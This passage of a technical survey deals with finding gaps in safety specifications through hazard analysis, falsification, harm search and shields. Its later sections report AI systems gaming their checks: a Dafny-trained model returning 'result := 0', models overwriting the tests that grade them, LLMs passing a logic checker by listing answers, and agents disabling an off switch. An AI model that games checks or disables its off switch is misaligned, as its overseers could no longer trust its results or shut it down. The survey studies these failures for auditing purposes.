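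Another scenario can happen without operator error. Air gets into the feed line, and the valve that releases it is out of reach during a severe accident. The pump then breaks, and the water supply fails if nobody can connect an outside source.

A perfect score against the existing model is reassuring, but that model contains only what earlier analysts had found, so a hazard that both they and Koivisto overlooked would not have lowered the score. He was also comparing STPA with several methods used together rather than a single one. The component failures had come from FMEA alone, and the operator errors from a separate analysis of human reliability.

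Koivisto concludes that STPA offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time", although he considers it promising. Experts he spoke to thought the control diagram was the most useful part because it combined information from many documents in one picture. He thinks FMEA is probably better for single-component failures.

It is hard for STPA to show an advantage on the backup system because it has no automatic control. People open the valves and start the pump by hand, so there is no software that could issue a command at the wrong moment. The result is therefore little evidence of how STPA would perform on a door controller or a collision avoidance system. It does suggest that an auditor should not expect STPA to add much on simple equipment that other methods have already covered well.

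### Agreement between analysts

An auditor could also apply to hazards the overlap estimate described earlier for bug studies (the product of the two counts, divided by the number of shared findings). The estimate assumes that all hazards are about equally likely to be found, which is doubtful when some are obvious and others are obscure.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 50 obscure. Two analysts each have a 90 per cent chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each analyst finds 50 hazards. They share about 41 of these (50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.1²) and together find 59. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61, which suggests that only two hazards remain unfound when the true number is 41, nearly all of them obscure.

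The larger NRC groups may therefore have been consistent because they found most of what mattered, or because they found the same obvious things. Adding more analysts with the same training would not settle the question. Adding a tunnel firefighter or a train driver might, because hazards that are obscure to an engineer may be obvious to them.

An auditor can still treat low overlap as a warning, because if two careful analyses of the same system share few findings, many more hazards probably remain unfound. The Stuttgart experiment could have measured overlap for three pairs of methods on each system, but the published recall figures do not include it.

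### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can list hazards in seconds and has been trained on far more accident reports than any engineer has read. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026), GPT-5.5 Thinking suggested conditions in which a self-driving car's vision system might miss a pedestrian. Hüger reviewed the suggestions and kept six: darkness, people partly hidden by vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and crowds.

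The model's output had also included interactions at pedestrian crossings. Hüger dropped this condition because the simple signals available to him could not detect it reliably. The numbering in his published table skips from S2 to S4 where the condition would have been. An auditor who reviews only a final list of hazards could easily miss one that someone identified but removed for this reason.

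He then scored 1,000 photographs by how many of the conditions applied to each and how much weight he had given those conditions. Of the 200 with the highest scores, 98.5 per cent showed both one of the conditions and a pedestrian the detector had missed, compared with 34.0 per cent of 200 photographs picked at random.

Nearly the whole gap between 34.0 and 98.5 per cent comes from how the measure is defined, so this comparison does not show that the model chose good hazards. A photograph can count as a success only if it meets at least one of the listed conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 met none. A random sample could therefore be expected to score at most about 37 per cent, even if the detector missed someone in every photograph. The random sample came close to that limit, so the detector was missing people in nearly all the photographs that met any of the conditions.

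The labels can also miss people, because the software recognised small pedestrians, crowds and partly hidden people from the output of a pedestrian detector. If the detector finds nobody in a photograph, none of those three labels can apply, even if the street is full of people. Hüger acknowledges that the labels may fail in the same situations as the detector. The door system at Ealing Broadway had the same weakness.

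Hüger presents the language model as an optional aid whose suggestions engineers must review. He does not report what share of an expert's list the model found, how many of its suggestions were wrong, or how much its suggestions varied between runs. AgenTest's rules from general knowledge had an error rate of about one in five, but this is only a rough guide because those rules were for AI agents, and the rate for physical hazards could be quite different.

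Repeated runs would be an easy way to measure variation, but agreement between them would be weak evidence of completeness. Runs of one model share the same training, so they are likely to miss the same hazards, much like analysts from a single profession. The NRC's design, which withholds real flaws until the analysts have finished, would be a stronger test. It would need incidents that were unpublished when the model was trained, because a model that identifies the Warsaw braking problem may only be reproducing the accident report.

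## Automated search for unsafe behaviour

Hazard analysts, whether human or machine, have to think of a dangerous situation before they can write it down. An algorithm can instead run a simulator thousands of times and look for unsafe behaviour. The usual method is falsification, which searches for inputs that make the system break a rule. Jin and colleagues used it to refute mined requirements.

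Falsification finds individual violations of a specification. If it finds none, confidence grows with the number of simulations, but a violation may still exist. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure relative to a safety specification, as "any violation of that specification". A hazard that the specification omits doesn't count as a failure, so an auditor has to change the search target to find it.

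### Robustness

A formula is either true or false of a trace, which gives a search little guidance. Falsifiers therefore use robustness, a number ρ that is positive if the trace satisfies an STL formula and negative if it violates it. Its size is the margin. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0, a comparison on signals | the value of h at t |
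| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of their two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of their two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the highest value, over moments t′ between t + a and t + b, of the smaller of ψ at t′ and the lowest φ from t to t′ |

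The search is then a loop. An algorithm proposes an input u, the simulator M produces the trace M(u), and a monitor computes ρ(φ, M(u)). The algorithm uses the result to propose another input with a lower ρ, and stops when ρ is negative.

A standard test uses a simulated car with an automatic transmission, a model from the yearly competition that Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. The search controls the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) and records the car's speed, engine speed and gear. Rule AT1, G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period.

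Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare two inputs, neither of which uses the brake:

| Throttle | Top speed in the first 20 seconds | Robustness | Falsifier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full at first, then released | 119.6 | +0.42 | nothing |
| Full throughout | 120.2 | −0.21 | a violation |

The car in the top row passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end. At that point it is as dangerous to anyone in the road as the other car was at the same speed a little earlier. But the rule covers only 20 seconds, so the falsifier correctly reports only the full-throttle run. The margin does not predict later danger either, since a run that reached only 119 by 20 seconds and then kept accelerating would score +1, better than both of these runs.

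Robustness can also mislead a search for violations of the rule as written. Rule AT6a requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak minus 3,000, and 35 minus the peak speed. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the robustness is 500 whether the car reaches 30 or 40, so it gives the algorithm no information about speed until the engine's peak is close to or below 3,000.

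True-or-false facts cause a different problem because they have no margin. When a door opens on a moving train, the robustness of G(moving → closed) jumps from one fixed value to another, so it doesn't indicate beforehand how close the train is to a violation. An engineer could help the search by replacing "closed" with the width of the gap between the doors.

### Random inputs and reinforcement learning

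The simplest search tries inputs at random. It found no violation of AT1 in any of ten runs of 1,500 simulations each (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Part-X, a tool that estimates the share of possible inputs that violate a rule, put it at no more than about 0.07 per cent for AT1. This share is not the probability of a violation on the road, because drivers do not choose pedal positions at random and flooring the accelerator is fairly ordinary.

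Older falsifiers such as simulated annealing choose the whole input before the simulation starts. In 2018, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues let a learning program choose the next throttle and brake settings after seeing how the car had responded so far (*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Its reward at each step was e^(−ρ) − 1, with ρ measured at that moment. Under a speed limit of 120, the reward is about −0.33 at 119.6 and +0.22 at 120.2.

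Akazaki and colleagues compared two learning algorithms with two older methods on nine rules for the transmission model, with 20 attempts per rule and up to 200 simulations per attempt. Where the number of simulations differed significantly, a learning algorithm was best on five rules and an older method on one. On a plain speed limit, the learning algorithm DDQN succeeded in all 20 attempts and both older methods failed in all 20. But on a rule that the car must stay in first gear for a while after shifting into it, DDQN succeeded in only 2 attempts, while the older cross-entropy method succeeded in 17. They suggest that learning is less effective when signals take only a few values, as gears do, and that DDQN tends to choose extreme pedal positions.

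Later work has largely overcome this. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool that entered the 2026 competition, computes its reward from how much the car's latest behaviour contributed to a violation. It violated all ten transmission rules, including the four about gears, in every one of its ten runs, and needed an average of 13 to 53 simulations per rule. (These programs look for violations because engineers reward them for it. Agents that exploit gaps nobody asked them to find are a separate problem.)

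### LLM-Falsifier

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the search algorithm with a language model. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, prompts the model for an input that violates the rule. For AT1, the model returns ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spaced evenly over 50 seconds. The tool simulates them, adds the result to the prompt and prompts the model again, keeping the ten most recent attempts.

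The experiments tested four versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before. The first contains only numbered inputs, their ranges and past robustness scores. The second adds the formula and the signal names, such as "throttle" and "speed". The third adds output values from earlier simulations, and the fourth adds the signal value and time that determined the robustness, such as "speed = 119.6 at 20 seconds".

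With the plainest prompt, the small model gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to violate AT1 and failed in one of ten runs. With the formula and the names, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. On AT6a, where the car has to go fast while the engine turns slowly, names alone helped less, reducing the average from 42.6 simulations to 33.9. The fullest prompt reduced it to 9.7.

The main experiment used a larger model, gpt-5-mini, on 21 specifications from the 2025 competition. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked tools by how many of ten runs found a violation and then by the average number of simulations in the successful runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21. Two of the 14 were ties, so it did better than every existing tool on 12. These are some of its best and worst results, with successful runs followed by average simulations:

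| Specification | LLM-Falsifier | Best 2025 tool | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 10 of 10; 1.0 | 10 of 10; 4.8 | 0 of 10 |
| AT6a: low speed if the engine is slow | 10 of 10; 3.3 | 10 of 10; 7.4 | 10 of 10; 74.4 |
| CCx: five cars keep their distance | 10 of 10; 9.0 | 10 of 10; 110.5 | 7 of 10; 338.1 |
| AT51: stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 8.7 | 1 of 10; 923.0 |
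| NN: a levitating magnet settles in place | 1 of 10; 97.0 | 10 of 10; 2.0 | 10 of 10; 38.6 |
| SC: steam pressure stays within limits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 45.1 | 0 of 10 |

LLM-Falsifier found no violations of four specifications: AT51, AT54 (a similar rule for fourth gear), SC and a version of NN that tolerates larger position errors and so is harder to violate. Its runs were limited to 100 simulations each to save money, compared with 1,500 for the other tools, so a longer search might have found violations of some of these. The smaller budget does not explain the poor result on NN, because a random search that needs 38.6 simulations on average should succeed within 100 about nine times in ten, and LLM-Falsifier succeeded once.

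Random search is an important baseline because many of the specifications are easy to violate. It found violations in all ten runs on 12 of the 21 specifications. LLM-Falsifier needed fewer simulations on all of those except NN.

On six specifications, gpt-5-mini found a violation with its first input in every run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, which has no information about the system before its first simulation. The result is less impressive for AT1, because a tester who held each pedal either fully down or fully up would have only four combinations to try, one of which violates the specification. The transmission benchmark has also been public since 2015, so it may have been in the model's training data. A trial on an unpublished simulator with meaningful signal names would show how much of the advantage comes from understanding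 what the inputs mean and how much from memory.

GLLMPro, another tool that uses a language model, showed a similar pattern in the 2026 competition. It found a violation of AT1 on its first simulation in all ten runs. But on AT51 and AT54 it averaged 36.4 and 161 simulations, while random search needed 20.5 and 47.9 under the same input rules. The 2026 report does not name a winner among the eight tools.

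Both tools should improve with models stronger than gpt-5-mini, which is well behind the current ones. Language models are interesting to an auditor because of their general knowledge, which includes what a throttle does and presumably also that people need to get out of a burning train. But the prompt requests only violations of the written formula, so nothing directs the model to look for hazards that the formula omits.

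### Searching for harm that satisfies the formula

To look for omissions, an auditor can search for runs that satisfy the formula and cause harm anyway. This needs a second score, harm, computed separately from the formula, and a limit c above which a run counts as dangerous. The task is to find an input u such that

ρ(φ, M(u)) > 0 and harm(M(u)) > c.

An existing falsifier can search for runs in the specification gap without modification if the auditor gives it the formula φ → G(harm ≤ c). Every run that violates this formula satisfies the specification φ but exceeds the harm limit c at some point, so it is in the gap.

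In the transmission example, suppose the auditor treats any speed above 120 during the whole 50 seconds as harmful. The new formula is

G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) → G[0,50](speed ≤ 120).

The falsifier now reports the run in which the driver releases the throttle, because that run obeys the original rule but passes 120 later. It no longer reports the full-throttle run, which breaks the original rule and so satisfies the implication. AT6a has the same form, with engine speed in the first part and car speed in the second, so its results suggest that falsifiers can do this kind of search efficiently.

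The hard part is supplying the harm score. Robustness cannot serve as one, because it depends only on the trace, which may not record the fire. Somebody has to decide that people breathing smoke is bad and specify how to measure it. This is still easier than writing the missing clause, because the auditor only has to describe the loss, and the search can find which door behaviour causes it. A simulator can also record facts that no real sensor reports. Favarò and Saleh's formula G ¬A, "the accident never happens", is hard to check on a real train but simple to check in a simulation that tracks each passenger.

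The simulator must contain the hazard too. For the fire, it needs smoke that spreads, passengers who can be overcome by it, and a setting that lets the search start a fire. If its builders left any of these out, the search may report no harm however long it runs. Anyone who has built all three has already thought of fires, so the method is better at finding unexpected routes to a known kind of harm than at finding new kinds.

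### Experiments with a separate judge

Driving simulators can detect collisions, so they provide an obvious harm score. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translated Chinese traffic laws into a form of STL and searched for situations in which the driving software Apollo would break them. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws tested, and 173 of the generated test cases caused accidents.

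An auditor of the traffic laws would set aside those of the 173 cases in which Apollo broke a law and study the rest. A crash in which Apollo obeyed all the formulas would suggest that a clause is missing or that another driver was at fault. LawBreaker would find such a crash only by luck, because its search favours scenarios in which Apollo comes close to breaking a law.

The same project shows how much a simulator can leave out. Sun and colleagues could express 57 of 60 rules that apply to a driverless car in their language, but they could test only 24. They could not test the rule about crossing railway tracks, for instance, because the simulator's maps had none, and they could not test any of the 12 highway rules. On the vendor's advice, they also gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects instead of making it detect them, so a crash caused by failing to see a pedestrian could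 not occur in these tests.

The closest experiment to the search an auditor needs comes from software. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu present FAST, a tool that searches for versions of a program that pass formal verification but fail the project's ordinary tests. The specification corresponds to φ, and the tests, which Ji and Xu call a "referee", correspond to the harm score. FAST changes the program, whereas IronSpec makes small changes to the specification. FAST can therefore show which faulty programs verification would accept, even if the original program is correct.

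Ji and Xu tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a set of smart contracts for a digital currency. It found 404 places where it could change the code, and 16 changes passed verification. The developers accepted 13 of these as real omissions and fixed the specification. The most serious omission involved a line that adds one to an account's sequence number after each transaction. FAST changed the line to add zero, which would let an attacker resubmit an old payment and have it go through. The specification had no clause about the sequence number, but a test checked that it went up.

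The tests exposed 8 of the 13 omissions, 4 of them only after the developers had improved their test setup. The other five changes passed both verification and the tests, so people had to judge them by hand, which is the weakness of relying on tests to find omissions. Ji and Xu argue that separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the specification, the code and the tests. That is reasonable for a slip like the sequence number, but all three teams work from the same business requirements, so a hazard missing from those will probably be missing from the tests too.

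Trying every change is too slow for larger programs, so FAST can also use an evolutionary search. It counts the errors the verifier reports for each altered program and keeps altering the programs with the fewest, moving towards ones that pass. Ji and Xu used FAST to confirm 21 omissions in the specification of s2n, Amazon's software for secure web connections.

A search for harm may also give its highest scores to accidents the system could not have prevented. If someone jumps in front of a train at the last second, the harm score is very high, but no clause about the train could have saved them. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its formulas describe dangerous traffic situations to create, such as a car cutting in at close range, so it does not audit a safety specification.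 But a generated situation counts as valid only if the threatened car has a legitimate way to respond once it can observe the danger. The method produced at least one valid situation for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash event, as judged independently of the formulas. An auditor could likewise keep only the harmful runs in which a different action by the system would have prevented the harm.

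## What learning agents do when trained against a formal specification

Reinforcement learning also runs a system thousands of times, but it changes the system as it goes. A learning program, called an agent, tries actions and receives a number called a reward. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. If engineers reward the agent for satisfying a formula, it may learn to do so in a way they did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

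In experiments so far, agents trained against a formula have found some of its gaps quickly and missed others completely, so an auditor can't yet rely on training an agent to find them all.

### Why training can favour a gap

Suppose an agent operates the train doors. It gets a reward of 1 for each run that satisfies G(moving → closed), minus a small penalty each time it uses the door motor. Keeping the doors shut forever earns the full reward, and opening them at stations earns slightly less. An agent that tries both will drift towards keeping them shut. If the engineers also reward the agent for each passenger who boards, keeping the doors shut forfeits that reward, and the agent learns to open them at platforms.

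Without the motor charge or the boarding payment, both behaviours earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) expresses this as a sum. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program such as a proof checker or a set of tests computes the reward for a language model's answers. If the model gives a correct answer with probability p_G and a wrong answer that the program accepts with probability p_H, its expected reward is p_G + p_H. Both probabilities count equally, so the reward alone does not favour correct answers over accepted wrong ones.

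The split then depends on how the model behaved before training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward for y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer has the same reward, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Say a model begins with 30 per cent correct answers, 10 per cent wrong but accepted, and 60 per cent rejected. With a very weak penalty it ends up with 75 per cent correct and 25 per cent wrong but accepted. The wrong answers are now two and a half times as common, although they are still a quarter of everything accepted.

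In practice, training often has no such penalty, and a small lead can then grow. For a model that learns each prompt separately, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of π₁/π₂, the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers, changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the share of answers that the program accepts. Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead until nearly everything passes. In the example, training would favour the correct answer. With the starting figures swapped, it would favour the wrong one.

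### When training leaves a gap alone

An agent learns only from what it tries. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a gap, a training run of 200,000 attempts has only about an 18 per cent chance of exploiting it at least once.

Fires are a harder case because training, like the automated searches described earlier, cannot find a hazard that the simulator leaves out. The trained agent may still keep the doors shut in its first real fire, because its behavior then depends on what it learned at ordinary stops.

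A gap in the specification must also yield reward reliably before an agent learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the programs that compute rewards. In one, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Training with that checker reduced the share of correct answers to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate checker. When a trigger fooled the checker only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

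The number of tasks that share a gap also matters. Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13 per cent of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. After training, the figure was 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16 per cent when all 64 shared one.

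The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when an answer is rejected on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give it on the others. A trick that works on every problem is not suppressed in this way. The rise to 16 per cent is within the margin of error, and the ten runs behind it ended between 2 and 56 per cent. But when the team tripled the size of the training steps, wrong answers increased in all ten runs with the shared answer, by an average of 60 percentage points. Exploitation of the same gap can therefore fade or become dominant depending on the step size, which is not part of the specification.

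Results also vary between training runs in larger experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged the answers. Five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another study, models could overwrite the tests that graded them, and reinforcement learning alone led two of the eight models to do so. An auditor who trained only one agent could easily have missed these failures.

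### What a shield blocks

Engineers can also enforce a safety formula directly with a shield, a program that stops an agent from taking actions that would break the formula, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. It can go before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or go after the agent and replace the chosen action if it is unsafe.

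To build the shield, software treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It works out which states let the environment force a violation later, and the shield blocks any action that leads to those states. The shield therefore has to act early, as in one example where a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. The calculation needs a simplified model of the environment that allows for everything the real environment can do.

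Alshiekh and colleagues also require "minimum interference", meaning the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation of the written property. For G(moving → closed), the shield would stop the agent from opening the doors of a moving train or departing with them open, but it would let the agent open them onto a tunnel wall, close them on a hand, or keep them shut in a fire. A shield built this way prevents violations of the formula but, by design, does not narrow the specification gap.

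Newer shields handle uncertainty better. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers limits such as "bad states are reached with probability at most 0.1", but describes a shielded agent's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's behaviour from data. Statistical errors in a single estimate of each probability would weaken the guarantee, so the method uses a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The method needs to learn only the probabilities relevant to the safety specification, so it may never collect data about a hazard missing from it.

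A false environment assumption can make a shield completely ineffective. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller for a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and must stay off after methane appears because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

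The team trained agents for 200,000 steps under conditions that met this assumption, then tested them under conditions that could break it. Agents with a fixed shield enforcing both rules had a success rate of 1.00 in training and 0.00 in the test. When both dangers were present, the rules contradicted each other, so the shield had no safe action available.

Their own shield detects the broken assumption and rewrites the specification to require pumping at high water only if there is no methane. Agents with this shield scored 1.00 in both settings, but "success" means satisfying the rewritten rules, so water could rise for as long as the methane lasted without lowering the score. The team does add an assumption that the methane keeps clearing for long enough to pump. As with the conflicts in Thomas's door table, someone who knows the mine should still decide which danger takes priority.

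### A language model trained on Dafny's verdicts

The clearest case of a model exploiting weak formal contracts comes from Tan's (2026) master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, to write Dafny programs. Each of the 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks gave an English description, a formal contract and an empty method for the model to fill in.

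For each training task, the model wrote eight answers. An answer scored 1 if it compiled and passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Answers that changed the contract or switched off verification also scored 0, so the most obvious forms of cheating earned no reward.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. Because the reward includes partial credit, a score of 0.581 means that between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs passed verification. By the end of training, the validation reward had fallen to 0.539, although the reward on training tasks had reached 0.752.

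Tan then read the answers to five validation tasks that the software had logged throughout training. They had become short and repetitive. One task, called Cowbell Packing, had this postcondition:

ensures result >= 0

The model's whole program was "result := 0", which satisfies the contract but doesn't solve the problem. The contract doesn't specify what the result should be, much as the sorting contract described earlier did not require the output to contain the input's numbers.

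In another task, the contract required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), a function defined in the same file, and the model called that function. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, because the model avoided the intended exercise. But the answer is correct for every input, which shows that a model can game a training task even when the specification has no gap for a hazard auditor to report.

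Five tasks out of 265 show that the model exploited weak contracts, but they are too few to estimate how often. They also don't show whether training created the behavior. The original model could hardly write valid Dafny, so it would have scored close to zero even if it had tried to return 0 every time. Returning 0 satisfies any contract that requires only a non-negative number, which makes it the kind of shared trick that Li and colleagues' experiment suggests training will amplify.

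Tan next had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each task in the full benchmark on how faithful its contract was to the English description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how hard the task was. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, but only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the original experiment. The filter also removed easy tasks, so not all the discarded tasks were underspecified.

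On the filtered tasks, the reward on held-out problems rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 is not a reliable measure of how much of the original reward came from gaming, because the new tasks were also harder and came from more sources, and the model had to answer in a different format.

Later work protects the specification more thoroughly. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the specification in each submitted program with the original and look for statements that the verifier accepts without proof. A program that passes by weakening its specification receives a lower reward than a partial proof that does not use such shortcuts. After training with this reward, a model with 35 billion parameters verified 93.5 per cent of held-out code-generation tasks on DafnyBench, a collection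 of human-written programs, up from 66.1 per cent.

These checks take the given specification as correct, so "result := 0" would still earn full marks on Cowbell Packing. Ma and colleagues also had the model repair real software projects by writing a patch and a separate verified program that captures the required behaviour. With help from a second model trained only to write proofs, up to 88.1 per cent of attempts produced a fully verified program and up to 72.5 per cent produced a patch that passed the project's hidden tests. Without that help, the best figures were 89.9 and 68.8 per cent. Either way, verified programs were more common than working patches. That gap is a useful warning, but it does not measure missing clauses. The verifier never examined the patch, so a model could prove the right behaviour in the verified program and still implement it badly in the patch.

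### Policies that satisfy a formula without using it

Vacuity, in which a clause has no effect on the result, can also arise through learning. Bacchiani measures it in trained agents. His main example is the grid game FrozenLake with an added rule:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The last clause is the added rule, which requires a player who enters an "act" square to visit a "reset" square later. Two paths each reach the goal in eight moves. One enters the act square and later visits reset. The other avoids the act square, so the reset rule never applies. An ordinary evaluation gives both paths the same perfect result.

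To distinguish them, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids the act square still satisfies the formula, so the reset clause did no work there. The other path now fails, so it needed the clause. For a policy π, the vacuity score is

V(π) = 1 − Pr(the clause was needed | the run satisfies the formula).

The score is 0 if every successful run needed the clause and 1 if none did. Bacchiani also calculates the lowest score a successful policy could get. In FrozenLake this is 0, so the game doesn't force an agent to avoid the act square.

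He trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and compared their vacuity scores with those of equally successful agents. Agents rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the formula, scored 0.237 higher on average. Agents that also received hints about their progress towards satisfying it scored 0.165 lower. For agents rewarded only for the game itself, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

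A high score means that the successful runs provide no evidence about what the agent would do after entering the act square. It doesn't mean that the policy is dangerous, and avoiding the square may be the most sensible choice. Similarly, a door agent could satisfy G(emergency → F open) in a simulator without emergencies, but its runs would provide no evidence about what it would do in one. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the condition to occur.

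The six patterns he found, which he calls regimes, have different practical consequences:

| Regime | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess: equally successful agents use a clause differently | FrozenLake | Vacuity 0.237 above comparable agents with payment at the end, 0.165 below with hints |
| Invariance: every kind of training gives the same result | Taxi | All agents avoid the situation that calls for maintenance |
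| Attenuation: agents differ, but the reward does not explain why | Office deliveries | All 300 policies succeed, and each clause is vacuous in about half |
| Trade-off: the task reward conflicts with the formula | A robot with an off switch | 47 of 50 agents paid for the task alone disable the switch; none of those paid for the formula do |
| Learnability split: only some rewards teach a successful policy | A grid with bombs | 28 of 28 agents succeed with hints, 0 of 28 with either other reward |
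| Ablation hazard: weakening a clause is not a valid test | 173 published specifications | 631 of 4,526 parts pass the basic checks |

Of these games, the off-switch game most closely resembles a specification with a missing safety clause. The task reward favoured disabling the switch and contained no rule against it, and nearly every agent disabled it. In another game, where drinking whisky makes the player's later moves unreliable, the best policy under the task reward was safe, but only 27 of 50 agents initially learned a fully safe policy. Longer training fixed this. An agent can therefore be unsafe because of incomplete learning as well as a faulty reward.

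Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, training a new agent and comparing that agent with the original. Suppose φ_strong implies φ_weak and some policy satisfies φ_strong with probability 1. Every run that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak, so this policy earns the highest possible reward under both. The theorem covers rewards given at the end of a run and his particular system of hints.

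For the train doors, let φ_weak be G(moving → closed), and let φ_strong add the emergency clause G(stopped ∧ emergency → F open). An agent that satisfies both clauses gets a perfect score under either formula. If agents trained on the two formulas behave differently, the one trained on φ_weak may have settled on a different policy that also gets a perfect score under φ_weak. If the agent trained on φ_weak still opens the doors in an emergency, that does not show that the emergency clause was unnecessary.

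Simpler problems often rule out this experiment. Bacchiani tried weakening each of the 4,526 parts of the 173 published specifications. In 3,482 cases the result matched that of weakening some other part, and only 631 parts passed all the basic checks. These figures apply to one kind of experiment and don't measure how many of the specifications are unsafe.

Training can still measurably affect behaviour. When Bacchiani rewarded one group of 50 agents for visiting the act square and another 50 for avoiding it, every agent learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. All these games are small enough for him to calculate the best policy exactly. With a large neural network, an auditor would have to estimate the vacuity score from a sample of runs, and the lowest possible score would be much harder to establish.

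### Gaming a checker of logical rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a gap in a checker for reasoning tasks. Each task describes some toy trains, tells the model which of them go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes east".

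To detect this, the team renames the trains and cars and checks the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. They gave each model 1,000 tasks and counted the answers that passed the ordinary check and failed after renaming:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
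| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B | 0 each |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 each |

Helff and colleagues overstate their result when they call the behaviour systematic in models trained with RLVR. Three of the eight RLVR entries in their table have no shortcuts, and one small model accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. They also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The pattern within the table is more informative. Shortcuts became more common on harder tasks and with more reasoning effort, and OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3 32B, took some shortcuts while the earlier model took none. All these models are now well behind the best available.

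The training experiment is better evidence about cause. The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored equally well on both checkers. Then its score on the ordinary checker kept rising while its score on the renaming checker levelled off, and after 500 steps the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The second copy never developed this gap.

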